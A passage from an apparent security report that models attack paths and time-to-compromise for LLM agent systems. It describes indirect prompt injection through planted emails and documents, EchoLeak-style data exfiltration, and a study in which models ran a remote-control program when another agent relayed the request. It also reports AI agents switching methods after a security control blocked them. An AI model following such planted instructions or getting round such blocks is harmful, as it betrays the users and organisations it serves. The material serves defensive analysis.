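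The sample is better evidence about the edges SCAN-MCP finds than about the ones it misses. When the researchers turned off some of its filters, the share of correct reports fell from 83% to 32%, but the number of confirmed chains rose from 19 to 27. The full version had missed at least eight real chains on those servers. The sample also included no chains from servers with 50 or more tools, which accounted for 31% of all reported chains. The researchers called the tools themselves, so their tests show that the tools permit these chains but don't measure how often a hijacked agent would complete one.

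SCAN-MCP also misses chains that span several servers. If the mail assistant's mailbox and the document server were separate MCP servers, SCAN-MCP would miss the path between them. It doesn't read a company's permission settings either, so it can't determine whether the worker's account may run scripts or only fetch files. Zha and colleagues mention other scanners that check deployed configurations and permissions, such as snyk-agent-scan, but don't include them in their comparison.

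Free text causes a different problem, because an edge alone doesn't show what an attacker can send along it. ATAG's facts can record the type of data that passes between two agents, but its rules ignore it. The graph would have the same edge whether the mail assistant could send the worker any message or only a file name from a fixed list, although an attacker could do much less with the file name. Free text can also hide an attack from anyone who inspects the edges separately. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which harmless fragments of text became harmful once an agent combined them.

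Memory adds edges between sessions. The mail assistant's notes connect Monday's mail to Tuesday's tasks, but a diagram of one morning's work would omit that connection. ATAG has a label for long-term memory, but neither of its test applications uses it. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Agent-BOM, a graph that covers long-term memory. It links an inventory of the agent's models, tools and stored memory to a record of what the agent did with them. An auditor starts from a suspicious event, traces it back to its source and forward to its effects, and checks whether anyone had authorised the action. The researchers used Agent-BOM to reconstruct the whole chain in each of four staged attacks on the agent platform OpenClaw. In one of these attacks, text planted in memory during one session caused harm in another.

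A graph built from records can only contain paths an agent has already taken, and it may include links that had no effect on the outcome. Yang and colleagues point out that a dependency graph doesn't prove causation, and recommend replaying the run or removing the suspected link to see whether the harm still occurs.

A harness can also extend the graph while the agents are working. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, a January 2026 paper, describes a defence called SEAgent that adds a node for every tool call. In the paper's example, a text message contains an instruction meant for the agent that controls a phone's settings. The agent that reads messages passes the instruction on. SEAgent adds that handoff to the graph as an edge and blocks the settings agent's tool call. Nobody has to draw the edge in advance, but SEAgent must act in the moment before the call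 runs.

Someone also has to write the rules, and language models may be able to help. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o to draft MulVAL rules for testing ordinary networks. Each step in the resulting paths is labeled with the fact or rule behind it, so a person can check whether the model got it right. The method seems usable on agent systems too, though someone would need to check those rules in the same way.

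Analysts can also plan for edges they don't know about by adding an invented fact and running the analysis again. For the mail assistant, they might add that outsiders can edit the price list the worker reads. If that alone gives an attacker a path to the document server, the company should find out who can edit the file.

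## Fewest steps, best odds and least time

The "shortest" path through an attack graph can be the one with the fewest steps, the one most likely to work or the one that takes the least time, and these may be three different paths. *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics Using Attack Graphs* (Abraham and Nair, 2015) sorts network security metrics into classes that include all three meanings: structural (based only on the shape of the graph), probability-based and time-based. Dehghantanha's privilege-escalation distance is a structural metric.

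### Three paths to one goal

Suppose a path has n steps, and step i works with probability pᵢ on one try. If the steps are independent, the chance that every step works on the first try is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

An attacker who can repeat a failed step will succeed more often but take longer. Suppose each try at a step takes t seconds and succeeds with probability p. After each try, the attacker has to start the step again with probability 1 − p, so the expected time T for the step satisfies T = t + (1 − p)T, which gives T = t/p. A step that works one time in ten takes ten tries on average. The expected time for the whole path is t₁/p₁ + t₂/p₂ + … + tₙ/pₙ.

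In this invented example, three paths lead to the same goal:

| Path | Steps | Chance that each step works | Seconds per try | Odds on one try | Expected time with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 and 0.5 | 60 each | 0.05 | 720 seconds |
| B | 4 | 0.8 each | 10 each | 0.41 | 50 seconds |
| C | 3 | 0.9 each | 2, 2 and 3,600 | 0.73 | About 4,004 seconds |

Path A has the fewest steps, C has the best odds and B takes the least time. C is slow because its last step waits for a person, such as an employee approving a request. If the company replaced that employee with an automatic check that took two seconds and approved the same share of requests, C's expected time would fall from over an hour to less than seven seconds, but its step count and odds would stay the same.

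The expected time is only an average. One attacker in twenty would get through path A without a failure and finish in two minutes.

An attack path with more steps can take less time. Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche (1996), in *Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security*, give an example in which an ordinary Unix user wants the privileges of another account. A direct, one-step attack takes a week on average. When they include every path, the average drops to 0.305 weeks, or about a day and a half on their scale, mainly because of a path of six quick steps through other accounts. They assumed these times for illustration.

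### Searching a larger graph

With hundreds of paths, an analyst needs a search method. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest route on a map, adds up the edge lengths along each route and works as long as no length is negative. The analyst sets each edge's length to 1 to find the path with the fewest steps, or to t/p to find the fastest path.

Taking logarithms turns the product of the steps' probabilities into a sum. If each edge has length −log p, where p is the step's probability of success, the path with the smallest total length has the best odds. With natural logarithms, the totals are 3.00 for A, 0.89 for B and 0.32 for C. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) proves this equivalence for attacks on telephone networks. It also extends the result to targets of different value V, where the attacker's best choice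 has the largest log V minus path length. A step with zero probability has no logarithm, as *FASHION* (2019) points out, so the analyst should leave it off the graph.

The search is this easy only when each step depends on a single earlier position, as in a state graph. In an attribute graph, a rule may need several goals at once, and adding up lengths can count a shared goal twice, much as ATAG's formula did for the email application. Even the minimum step count can then be hard to compute, because finding the smallest set of exploits is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large graph.

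### Failures and alarms

The retry formula assumes that an attacker loses only time when a try fails and keeps all earlier progress. If any failure instead sends the attacker back to the beginning, perhaps because the agent's session ends, the expected times become 1,320 seconds for A, 72 for B and about 4,005 for C. The order doesn't change, but A takes nearly twice as long as before because its second step fails half the time, and after each failure the attacker must repeat the difficult first step.

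Alarms matter more, because the paths differ widely in how often an attacker fails. An attacker who can retry without penalty fails an average of ten times on path A before reaching the goal, once on B, and once in every three attacks on C. If each failure has probability a of raising an alarm that ends the attack, the chance of getting through a step is p/(p + a(1 − p)), where p is the chance that a single try succeeds. With a = 0.1, the attacker completes A 48% of the time, B 91% and C 97%. If every failure ended the attack, these figures would fall to the one-try odds. The odds are therefore the better guide to which path to fix when the defender watches failed attempts closely, and the expected time is the better guide when nobody is watching.

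The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose an attack works on one attempt in ten. If the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will work 65% of the time. But if the attack always works on one company's agent in ten and never on the other nine, ten attempts on the same agent are no better than one. The test results for GPT-5.6 Sol described earlier fall between these two cases. At its one-attempt rate, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would have succeeded 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20%.

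If some systems resist every attempt, the expected time is infinite, because some attackers never finish. The older models exclude this possibility. Dacier and colleagues give each attack a constant success rate λ, with a mean time of 1/λ, so an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds. Their 1/λ corresponds to t/p in the retry formula. Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche use the same model in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security* and say that they don't consider attackers who give up.

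### Steps that succeed together

Multiplying success rates assumes the steps are independent. In an agent system, the same model may carry out several of them, and a model that has treated planted text as instructions once may well do so again. Suppose that on path B, success at the first step raises the chance of each later step from 0.8 to 0.99. All four steps then succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.78, almost twice the 0.41 in the table, and most of the remaining chance of failure is at the first step.

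Testing the steps separately could miss dependence between them. If the first step works in 80% of runs, and the second works in 99% of those runs and 4% of the others, the second step's overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.04, which is still 0.80. To detect the dependence, a tester has to run the whole chain or record which steps succeed together.

The success rates of separate steps give only a range for the success rate of the whole path. A path can't work more often than its least reliable step, and its odds are lowest when the failures of different steps overlap as little as possible. The range is 0 to 0.10 for A, 0.20 to 0.80 for B and 0.70 to 0.90 for C. B might have better odds than C, which isn't apparent from the table. The effect on time is smaller. With the later steps at 0.99, B's expected time falls from 50 seconds to 43.

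### Attackers without a map

All three rankings identify the best path for an attacker who can see the whole graph. Ortalo and colleagues find this unsatisfactory because, in their graphs of user accounts, an attacker would need the privileges of every account to draw the graph, and would then have no reason to attack. They compare two kinds of attacker who discover the system as they go, one who can return to options passed over earlier and one who never turns back.

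The difference is large for paths A, B and C. Suppose an attacker who never turns back works on the first step of all three paths at once and follows whichever opens first. If we treat p/t as a constant success rate, C opens first 85% of the time because its first step is quick and easy, and the attacker then has to wait for the employee. Adding path C therefore raises this attacker's average time to the goal from 51 seconds to about 57 minutes. An attacker who can turn back would stop waiting and take B. Ortalo and colleagues show that an extra path always reduces the average time for such an attacker.

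Defenders shouldn't count on attackers getting stuck, because an attacker who has already studied the product may know which path to take. Aim's researchers, for example, had studied Copilot before they sent their one email.

### Older path metrics

Network researchers have used path lengths to compare systems since the 1990s. Idika and Bhargava, in *Extending Attack Graph-Based Security Metrics and Aggregating Their Application*, review three of these metrics: the length of the shortest path, the number of paths and the mean path length. They measure length in exploits, but note that other analysts count conditions, or both.

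The shortest-path metric ignores every path but the shortest. Idika and Bhargava compare a network that has seven one-exploit paths to the target with a network that has one such path and several longer ones. Both score 1, and closing six of the seven paths in the first network would not improve its score. The metric can also make a system with more flaws look safer. Suppose one web server gives control to anyone who finds its administration page, while another also requires a login that an attacker can bypass. The second server has an extra flaw and a better score. That ranking is reasonable if the bypass is difficult, but means little if it works every time. *Threat Modelling in Internet of Things (IoT) Environment Using Dynamic Attack Graphs* (2023) adds that attackers may prefer a longer path that suits their skills.

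Counting attack paths ignores how hard each one is, so a network with twenty very hard paths may be safer than one with a single easy path. Mean path length can also mislead. If a network has seven one-step paths, removing six of them leaves the mean unchanged, while adding a long path raises the mean and makes the network look safer.

Idika and Bhargava propose dividing the mean path length by the number of paths, with a smaller result indicating a less secure network. This handles the seven-path case, since the result rises from 1/7 to 1 when the company closes six paths. But it doesn't fully solve the problem of detours. Paths A, B and C have a mean length of 3, so the normalised mean is 3/3, or 1. Adding a fourth path of twelve steps raises the mean to 5.25 and the normalised mean to 1.31, so the system appears more secure even though the attacker still has the first three paths and has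 gained a fourth. Idika and Bhargava recommend using several metrics together, but when the metrics disagree, the analyst still has to decide which one matters most.

They argue for counting exploits because nobody could obtain reliable success probabilities for real networks, and a count is at least a sound lower limit on the number of exploits an attacker needs. *Composite Metrics for Network Security Analysis* (Enoch, Hong and colleagues, 2020) uses probabilities anyway. In its example of seven computers, two paths of three computers each have a 0.14 and a 0.11 probability of success, and a path of four computers has a 0.03 probability. These figures come from dividing severity ratings by ten, so a flaw rated 7.5 gets a 0.75 chance of success. A severity rating doesn't measure how often an attack works, so the ranking is less informative than it looks. Better data is available for agents,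 because a tester can run the same attack hundreds of times and count the successes.

### Counting unknown flaws

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. In *k-Zero Day Safety*, Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013) assume that nobody can estimate how likely such flaws are, so they count how many different ones an attacker would need. The smallest number that suffices is k, and a higher k means a safer network.

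In their opening example, an attacker outside a small network wants control of an inner computer. Each of the three routes takes two exploits. On one route, the attacker breaks into an outer computer through its remote-login program and then uses the same flaw on the inner one. That route needs only one unknown flaw, so k is 1. If the administrator restricts who can connect to the outer computer's login program, the route also needs a flaw in the restriction, and k rises to 2. The shortest path has two exploits before and after the change, so a step count would not reflect the improvement. Counting a shared flaw only once is a simple way to allow for steps that succeed together.

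The metric can also show when a precaution makes a network less secure. In another example, Wang and colleagues add a backup server to a network where k is 2. Depending on where the administrator puts the server and which connections the firewalls allow, k stays at 2, falls to 1 or rises to 3.

Finding the exact value of k is NP-hard in general, though checking whether it reaches a small fixed threshold is much easier. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues point out in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the method also assumes a complete attack graph, which agent systems are unlikely to have. Because k treats all unknown flaws as equally hard to find and exploit, it doesn't measure how long an attack would take.

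For the mail assistant, k is 0, because the attack uses only weaknesses the company already knows about. Many other agents that read outside text presumably also score 0, so k can't show which of them is safer. k would be more useful if ordinary software, rather than a model, checked the origin of every task before a script could run. An attacker would then need an unknown flaw in that software, and k would rise to 1.

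## How time-to-compromise is estimated and observed

The times for paths A, B and C were invented. For a real system, an analyst can estimate time-to-compromise from the system's known flaws and the attacker's skill, or measure it from the logs after an attack. The estimates below are in days or months, while many of the measurements are in minutes. Much of the gap arises because the two methods count time from different starting points.

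### Three ways into a component

McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, modelled an attacker who wants a certain level of privilege on one component of a network, such as a server. The attacker is in one of three situations:

1. The component has a known vulnerability, and the attacker already has an exploit for it, meaning a working way to take advantage of it.
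2. The component has a known vulnerability, but the attacker must find or write an exploit.
3. No known vulnerability is any use to the attacker, who has to discover a new one or wait for somebody else to.

Suppose there are k known vulnerabilities in the world, v of them on this component, and the attacker has m exploits ready. If those exploits are spread evenly over all known vulnerabilities, about vm/k of them will fit the component on average. The chance that at least one fits is

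P₁ = 1 − e^(−vm/k).

McQueen and colleagues set k to 9,447, the number of distinct entries in a public database. They set m to 50 for a novice, because a website offered 50 exploits that were trivial to use, and to 450 for an expert. For a component with ten vulnerabilities, vm/k is 500/9,447, or 0.053, for the novice and 4,500/9,447, or 0.476, for the expert. P₁ is therefore about 5% for the novice and 38% for the expert.

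An attacker with an exploit ready needs one eight-hour working day on average, whatever their skill. An attacker without one picks vulnerabilities at random and spends an average of 5.8 days on each until one proves usable. That figure is the average time in 2004 between the announcement of a vulnerability and the appearance of exploit code. An expert can use any vulnerability, so the first try works, but a novice can use only 15% of them and may need several tries. An attacker who has no usable vulnerability must wait for new ones, which turn up about once a month. This takes an expert 21 days on average and a novice 193, because the novice can't use most of them.

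The combined estimate weights the three mean times t₁, t₂ and t₃ by the chance of each situation:

T = P₁t₁ + (1 − P₁)(1 − u)t₂ + (1 − P₁)u t₃

The term u is the chance that none of the known vulnerabilities is usable. If the attacker can use a share f of all vulnerabilities, u = (1 − f)^v. For the expert facing ten vulnerabilities, u is 0 and T is 0.38 × 1 + 0.62 × 5.8, or about 4.0 days. For the novice, u is 0.20 and T is about 55 days.

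Neither average describes a typical attack. The expert has a 38% chance of needing only about a day. The novice has to wait for a new vulnerability in just 19% of cases, but those cases account for about two-thirds of the 55-day average. Most novices who succeed would do so well before day 55.

### A control system before and after an upgrade

*Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006) extends the estimate from one component to a whole attack by using a compromise graph. Each node is a stage of the attack, such as holding administrator privileges on a particular machine. Each edge's length is the expected number of days to get from one stage to the next. The path with the shortest total time is the dominant path.

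The method was applied to CS60, a small industrial control system. For an expert attacker who wanted to operate the equipment, the dominant path took 5.9 days and had three edges: one day of reconnaissance, 2.9 days to take over the most vulnerable machine, and two days to get from there to the equipment.

A security upgrade then cut the number of vulnerabilities a scanner found across the whole system from 154 to 21, a fall of 86%. On the most vulnerable machine, the number fell by only 42%, from 19 to 11. The estimated time to take over that machine changed as follows.

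| Attacker | Days before | Days after | Rise in days | Fall in estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55.5 | 79.1 | 43% | 30% |
| Beginner | 13.2 | 15.2 | 15% | 13% |
| Intermediate | 6.5 | 7.6 | 17% | 14% |
| Expert | 2.9 | 3.8 | 31% | 24% |

McQueen and colleagues state that the upgrade increased time-to-compromise by "only 13% to 30%". Those percentages match the last column, which shows the reduction in risk if risk is inversely proportional to time (1 minus the old time divided by the new). Time-to-compromise rose by 15% to 43%. The novice's times are also hard to reproduce. The published formula gives about 34 and 51 days for the novice, although it closely matches the other three rows.

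The case study shows why a system's security shouldn't be judged by its total or average number of vulnerabilities. The average per machine also fell by 86%, but the dominant attack path still ran through the worst machine, which the upgrade had improved least.

Even on that machine, the benefit depends on which vulnerabilities remain. By the formula, closing ten of the remaining eleven would add less than two days to the expert's time. Closing the last one would add about fifteen days, because the expert would then have to find a new vulnerability. McQueen and colleagues compare their model with a cruder one in which any known vulnerability leaves the machine open to attack, so the upgrade achieved nothing. They reject the cruder model as too pessimistic, but the two models give similar results for an expert.

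The upgrade has even less benefit over the whole path because it didn't change the estimated 60 days a beginner needs to get from the machine to control of the equipment. Adding two days to a 74-day path reduces the estimated risk by only 2.6%.

### How far to trust the estimates

McQueen and colleagues acknowledge that many of their inputs are guesses. One expert on their team judged that a novice could exploit three of 20 vulnerabilities, which gives the 15%. They chose the one-day average "somewhat arbitrarily", between the four hours or so that pairs of amateurs took in an experiment and the few days that another writer estimated. They also treat break-ins on different machines as independent even when the machines share a flaw.

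In the model, an attacker with a suitable exploit always succeeds eventually. Holm and Sommestad (2017), in *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, tested ready-made exploits they chose using vulnerability scan results. Only 8 of 1,223 attempts worked, and all eight used the same exploit. McQueen and colleagues allow time for the attacker to adjust an exploit, so this result doesn't refute their assumptions about experts. But it suggests that they overestimate novices, since Holm and Sommestad conclude that such attacks are still too complicated for people who can't make those adjustments.

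Later researchers have kept the idea and changed the details. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski, 2018) calls the original one of the most successful security metrics in practice, but identifies several mathematical and methodological shortcomings. One problem appears in the ten-vulnerability example, where a novice can use 1.5 of the vulnerabilities, although the formula for the number of tries only makes sense for whole numbers. The new metric replaces the four skill levels with a continuous scale. Skill follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 that an analyst can shape to represent mostly weak attackers, mostly strong ones or a mixture. The metric also uses published data on each vulnerability's characteristics. Its predictions were more realistic than the original's on a national response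 team's vulnerability database, but an analyst still has to decide which attackers to expect. *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities* (Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt, 2022) revised the metric again for industrial control systems, the kind of system it was first developed for.

A more basic criticism is that waiting times may not follow the exponential distribution these models assume. McQueen and colleagues assume that new usable vulnerabilities arrive at a constant rate, as Dacier and colleagues did for successful attacks. This means a system that has survived a year is as likely to be compromised the next day as it was on its first day. Hannes Holm tested this kind of assumption in *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014), using intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers, and found that other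 distributions fitted the waiting times better.

The shape of the time-to-compromise distribution matters because two systems can have the same average and very different early risk. If an attacker needs ten days on average and the waiting time is exponential, the chance of compromise on the first day is about 10%. Suppose instead that half of the companies using a product have a weak configuration that takes one day on average to compromise, and the other half have a strong one that takes 19. The average is still ten days, but if waiting times are exponential within each group, 34% of the companies are compromised on the first day. Agents may well be a mixture like this, since their tools and filters differ.

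### Preparation, waiting and execution

The McQueen model treats time as a measure of the attacker's effort, which it assumes the attacker spends evenly. An indirect prompt injection doesn't fit that description, because the attacker may work for weeks, then do nothing, and then have the victim's own agent carry out the attack. Three separate clocks describe this better:

- Preparation runs from the start of the attacker's work until the planted text is in place.
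- Waiting runs from then until an agent reads the text.
- Execution runs from that reading until the system enters the goal state.

Suppose an attacker spends 20 days preparing an email for the mail assistant. The email arrives at 3 p.m., the assistant reads it at 8 a.m. the next day, and the attacker's script runs on the document server two minutes later. Time-to-compromise is 20 days, 17 hours and two minutes. If the company made the attack take twice as long to prepare, the total would almost double, which might discourage some attackers, but the person on duty would still have only two minutes to respond between the assistant reading the email and the script running.

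The three situations in the McQueen model mostly concern preparation. An attacker may already have text that works against the agent's model and tools, may need to adapt a known technique, or may have to find a new weakness. With a widely sold agent, the attacker prepares once and can reuse the result, as with EchoLeak. Averaging preparation time over all victims would also be misleading, because the first attack includes all of it.

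The victim's routine determines most of the waiting time. A message that arrives at a random time waits 12 hours on average if the assistant reads mail once a day, and hardly at all if the assistant processes each message on arrival. A document in a search index may wait much longer, or never be read, because someone has to ask a question that retrieves it. If the chance of that is 10% a day, the average wait is ten days. But an attacker who plants the same document at twenty companies has an 88% chance that at least one company's agent reads it on the first day.

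Execution is the easiest phase for a defender to see as it happens, because the agent's tool calls and delegated tasks can appear in the company's logs. Preparation mostly happens on the attacker's own machines, so the defender sees it only if the attacker tests ideas on the live system. Waiting falls between the two because the text is already in the company's mailbox or index, where a scan could find it, but nothing happens that would prompt anyone to look. After an attack, investigators can often work out how long the text waited by comparing the mail's delivery time with the agent's log, which helps with later attacks.

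For ordinary software flaws, public records do show how long one part of preparation takes, the time between the release of information and its use. In August, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that 88% of the exploitation it observed in the first half of the year, where exploit code was public, came within 48 hours of the code's release. This figure excludes flaws that nobody exploited and can't include attacks after June, so it probably overstates how quickly attackers use a typical flaw. Rapid7 gives an average of three days for high-severity vulnerabilities. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, estimates a mean of minus seven days for 2025, meaning that attackers typically used a flaw before a patch for it existed.

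Scanners also probe software for running agents for newly published flaws. The cloud security company Sysdig saw a scanner probing a flaw in PraisonAI, a framework for coordinating several agents, less than four hours after the flaw was published in May 2026.

These intervals start from different events, so they can't be combined into one trend, but they suggest that the model's 5.8 days is out of date. If that figure were two days, the expert facing ten vulnerabilities would need 1.6 days instead of 4.0. AI is not the only reason attackers have become faster. They were already speeding up before the most capable models appeared, according to a CrowdStrike (2026) article on the same August report. An attack that uses planted text may not depend on a software flaw, so its preparation time could be quite different.

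### Observed speeds

The most widely quoted measure of speed is breakout time, the interval between an attacker's entry into a network and the first move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. It described the change in the average as a 65% increase in speed from 2024, which implies that the average fell by about 40%, from about 48 minutes. An attacker who has reached a second system may still be far from full compromise. The average also excludes intrusions that never reached a second system, so it doesn't show how long a typical attacker would take.

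Sysdig's reconstructions of two attacks come closer to measuring a whole path. In the first attack, from November 2025, an attacker took over a company's Amazon cloud account. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, report that the attacker found working credentials in public storage, explored the account and tried to assume several roles with administrative-sounding names. That didn't give the attacker administrator access, so the attacker rewrote an existing automated function that ran with high privileges. The first version targeted a user who wasn't an administrator, but a later one created a key for a real administrator.

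The eight minutes are measured from the theft of the credentials to the successful run of that function. They include the failed attempts but not any time the attacker spent searching public storage. If the goal is an administrator account, full compromise took eight minutes, and the attacker's later actions don't count toward that time. Those actions included using 19 different identities, copying data and running AI models at the victim's expense.

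Brucato and Clark infer that a language model helped because the code was unusually thorough for how quickly it appeared, one session name included "claude", and a script referred to a code repository that doesn't exist. This evidence is fairly persuasive, but it doesn't show how much of the eight minutes' work a person did.

The second attack is better documented. On 10 May 2026 an attacker got in through a flaw in marimo, a program for writing and running code in a browser, and copied an internal database. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) gives a timeline detailed enough to time each stage.

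| Stage reached | Time (UTC) | Time until the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Server running marimo | 18:23:44 | 62 min 47 s |
| Company's cloud account | 19:26:31 | 3 min 59 s |
| Gateway to the internal network | 19:30:30 | 1 min 23 s |
| First query to the database | 19:31:53 | 30 s until the last recorded query |

Clark describes the attack as taking under an hour, but the timestamps add up to almost 69 minutes. According to the timeline, most of that was a 48-minute pause between the attacker leaving the first server, where they had collected cloud credentials, and first using those credentials. The accompanying text gives a gap of only four minutes, which doesn't fit the timestamps. Clark suggests that the attacker was moving the credentials from one set of tools to another during the pause.

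After the pause, the remaining three stages took less than six minutes. An average of 17 minutes per stage would not be close to the actual time for any of the four. It would also hide the pause, which was the defender's best opportunity because cancelling the stolen credentials then would have stopped the attack at the first stage.

Clark attributes the later stages to an AI agent. The attacker's commands included a planning note in Chinese, formatted their output for a program to read, and used passwords that earlier commands had just uncovered. The agent also requested a table without any evidence that it existed. An ordinary script would probably have needed advance knowledge of the database, and a person would have struggled to run eight sessions from six addresses in 113 seconds.

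Later figures are mostly single cases. In CrowdStrike's August report, a criminal group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) explains that the report includes automated attacks that earlier editions left out, so its figures can't easily extend the older series. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike had tracked 26 attackers using AI agents in 30 days, and that such attackers run full intrusions in minutes. Microsoft has also warned that AI is reducing the time attackers need after entry to minutes (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft*).

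*AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes a campaign against at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina. In one network, a security control blocked an attacking agent's first attempt, and the agent switched to another method 29 seconds later. The agent then took another 17 minutes to extract password data from the server that manages the network's accounts. The 29 seconds are closer to the time of one retry, t in the retry formula, than to a time-to-compromise. CrowdStrike found this attacker and three others because all four had left their tools in publicly readable folders, so the cases may not represent more careful attackers. The article also reports that CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time, and lists six time measures that could replace it, including separate ones for each stage.

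Some attacks with AI agents take much longer. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that agents helped an attacker do weeks of work in under ten hours. In July, an agent-driven attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, lasted four and a half days. It involved 17,600 actions, an average of one every 22 seconds (Docker, *17,600 Actions*, 2026). An attack can therefore take days even when each step is very fast.

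A short interval can also mean that the attacker did the work earlier. Kutscher reports that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and passing the access to another fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in, so there is little left to hand over. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that this pattern appeared in only 9% of the year's investigations. Attackers who want to steal secrets for months have no reason to hurry, and Mandiant's median dwell time (how long an attacker stays in a network before being detected) rose from 11 days to 14 over the same year.

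All of these figures come from companies that sell security products or services, and a 27-second breakout gives them better publicity than a slow, failed attack. However, Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and Rapid7 finds that people still drive most of the attacks it tracks. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) also concludes that AI has not greatly changed practical defence. The fast cases are good evidence of what attackers can now do, but much weaker evidence of how often they do it.

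Most of these are also AI-assisted attacks on ordinary networks, carried out by the attacker's own agent. In an indirect injection, the victim's agent carries out the attack, so the attack could be faster or slower. The mail assistant already has a route to the document server, so an attacker could skip the search for credentials that took up much of the November attack. But the attacker can't rewrite a planted email once the assistant has read it, while the agent in Argentina could change its method when something blocked it.

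A company can measure how long an attack takes to run on its own agents by planting harmless test instructions in a copy of the system and recording when the agent reads them and when it reaches the test goal. It should report the runs that never reach the goal separately and look at the fastest successful runs as well as the average. The result would apply only to the attacks the company tried, but the company would not have to guess the attacker's skill or how many exploits are in circulation.

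## What makes a short path practical

On the attack graph, someone attacking the mail assistant is two steps from the document server. Whether an attacker can rely on those steps depends on what the agents are allowed to read and send, whose permissions they act with, how often planted text works, and whether anyone has to approve the last action.

### Untrusted input, private data and a way out

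In 2025 the developer Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that are dangerous together: reading untrusted content, accessing private data and sending information outside. An agent with all three can follow an instruction planted in the content, collect the data and send it to the attacker. Copilot had all three when it was vulnerable to EchoLeak.

The outward channel is easy to overlook because it doesn't have to be a tool designed for sending data. In EchoLeak, it was the web address of an image. An agent with no tool for sending messages could still leak data through a web search.

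The three abilities don't have to belong to the same agent. Suppose the company lets only the worker open documents and only the assistant send mail. Neither agent can leak a document alone, but the assistant can ask the worker for one and mail it to a stranger. An analyst should look for all three abilities across every group of agents that can pass text to one another.

Willison's test concerns data theft. An attacker who wants to run scripts on the document server doesn't need a way to send data out, because the damage happens on the server itself. So an agent without the trifecta can still be on a path to full compromise if it acts with more authority than the people whose text it reads.

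### Confused deputies

The term "confused deputy" comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy about a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file, so the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write there, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

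One remedy is for the requester to supply the authority with the request. If users had to open the output file with their own permissions and pass it to the compiler, they couldn't have made it write to the billing file. This is harder with an agent because a single tool call may depend on an employee's instruction, a stranger's email and last week's notes, and the harness has no reliable way to tell whose permissions should apply.

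Delegation adds a second deputy, the worker agent. Even if the worker checked that a task came from the mail assistant, the check would pass during an attack because the assistant did send it. The worker then acts with its own permissions, so the attacker can use both agents' permissions after manipulating only the assistant.

### The same request from a fellow agent

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested how agents treat a harmful request when it reaches them by different routes. They built agents on 18 models available in July 2025. The attacker tried to make an agent install a program that would give the attacker remote control of the computer.

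In the first test, the attacker typed the request to an agent that could run commands. In the second, the researchers hid the request in a document that the agent retrieved while answering an innocent user's question. In the third, the agent that read the document couldn't run commands and had to send the request to another agent that could.

| How the request arrived | Models that ran the program at least once |
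|---|---|
| Typed by the attacker | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Hidden in a retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Passed on by a fellow agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

These percentages are shares of models, not the chance that one attempt works. Lupinacci and colleagues wrote six versions of the request, ran each up to three times per model, and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. A model that complied once is therefore counted the same as one that always complied. They also report the success rate of the most effective single version for each route. It was 0.778 for the poisoned document, which corresponds to 14 of the 18 models, and 1 for the fellow agent.

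Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 all refused the request in the document, but ran the program when another agent asked. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents. A simpler explanation is that the second agent's only job was to carry out what the first one sent, and it received the command without the urgent wording that surrounded it in the document. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, but in either case the attacker didn't have to persuade the second agent.

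Recognising an attack didn't always prevent it. When the attacker typed the request, five models identified it as malicious but still ran the program.

The researchers repeated the tests on three of the models with a narrower tool, meant only to check a network connection. The typed request and the poisoned document still worked, because the agents copied the attacker's extra command into the tool's input. The request through a fellow agent failed on all three, because the second agent kept only the network address it needed. But when the tool was a file-search program with an option for running other programs, all three models carried out the attack even through a fellow agent. A handoff can therefore filter out an attack if the second agent needs only a small part of the message, as the mail assistant's worker would if it accepted only file names. Having ordinary software enforce that limit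 is safer than leaving it to a model.

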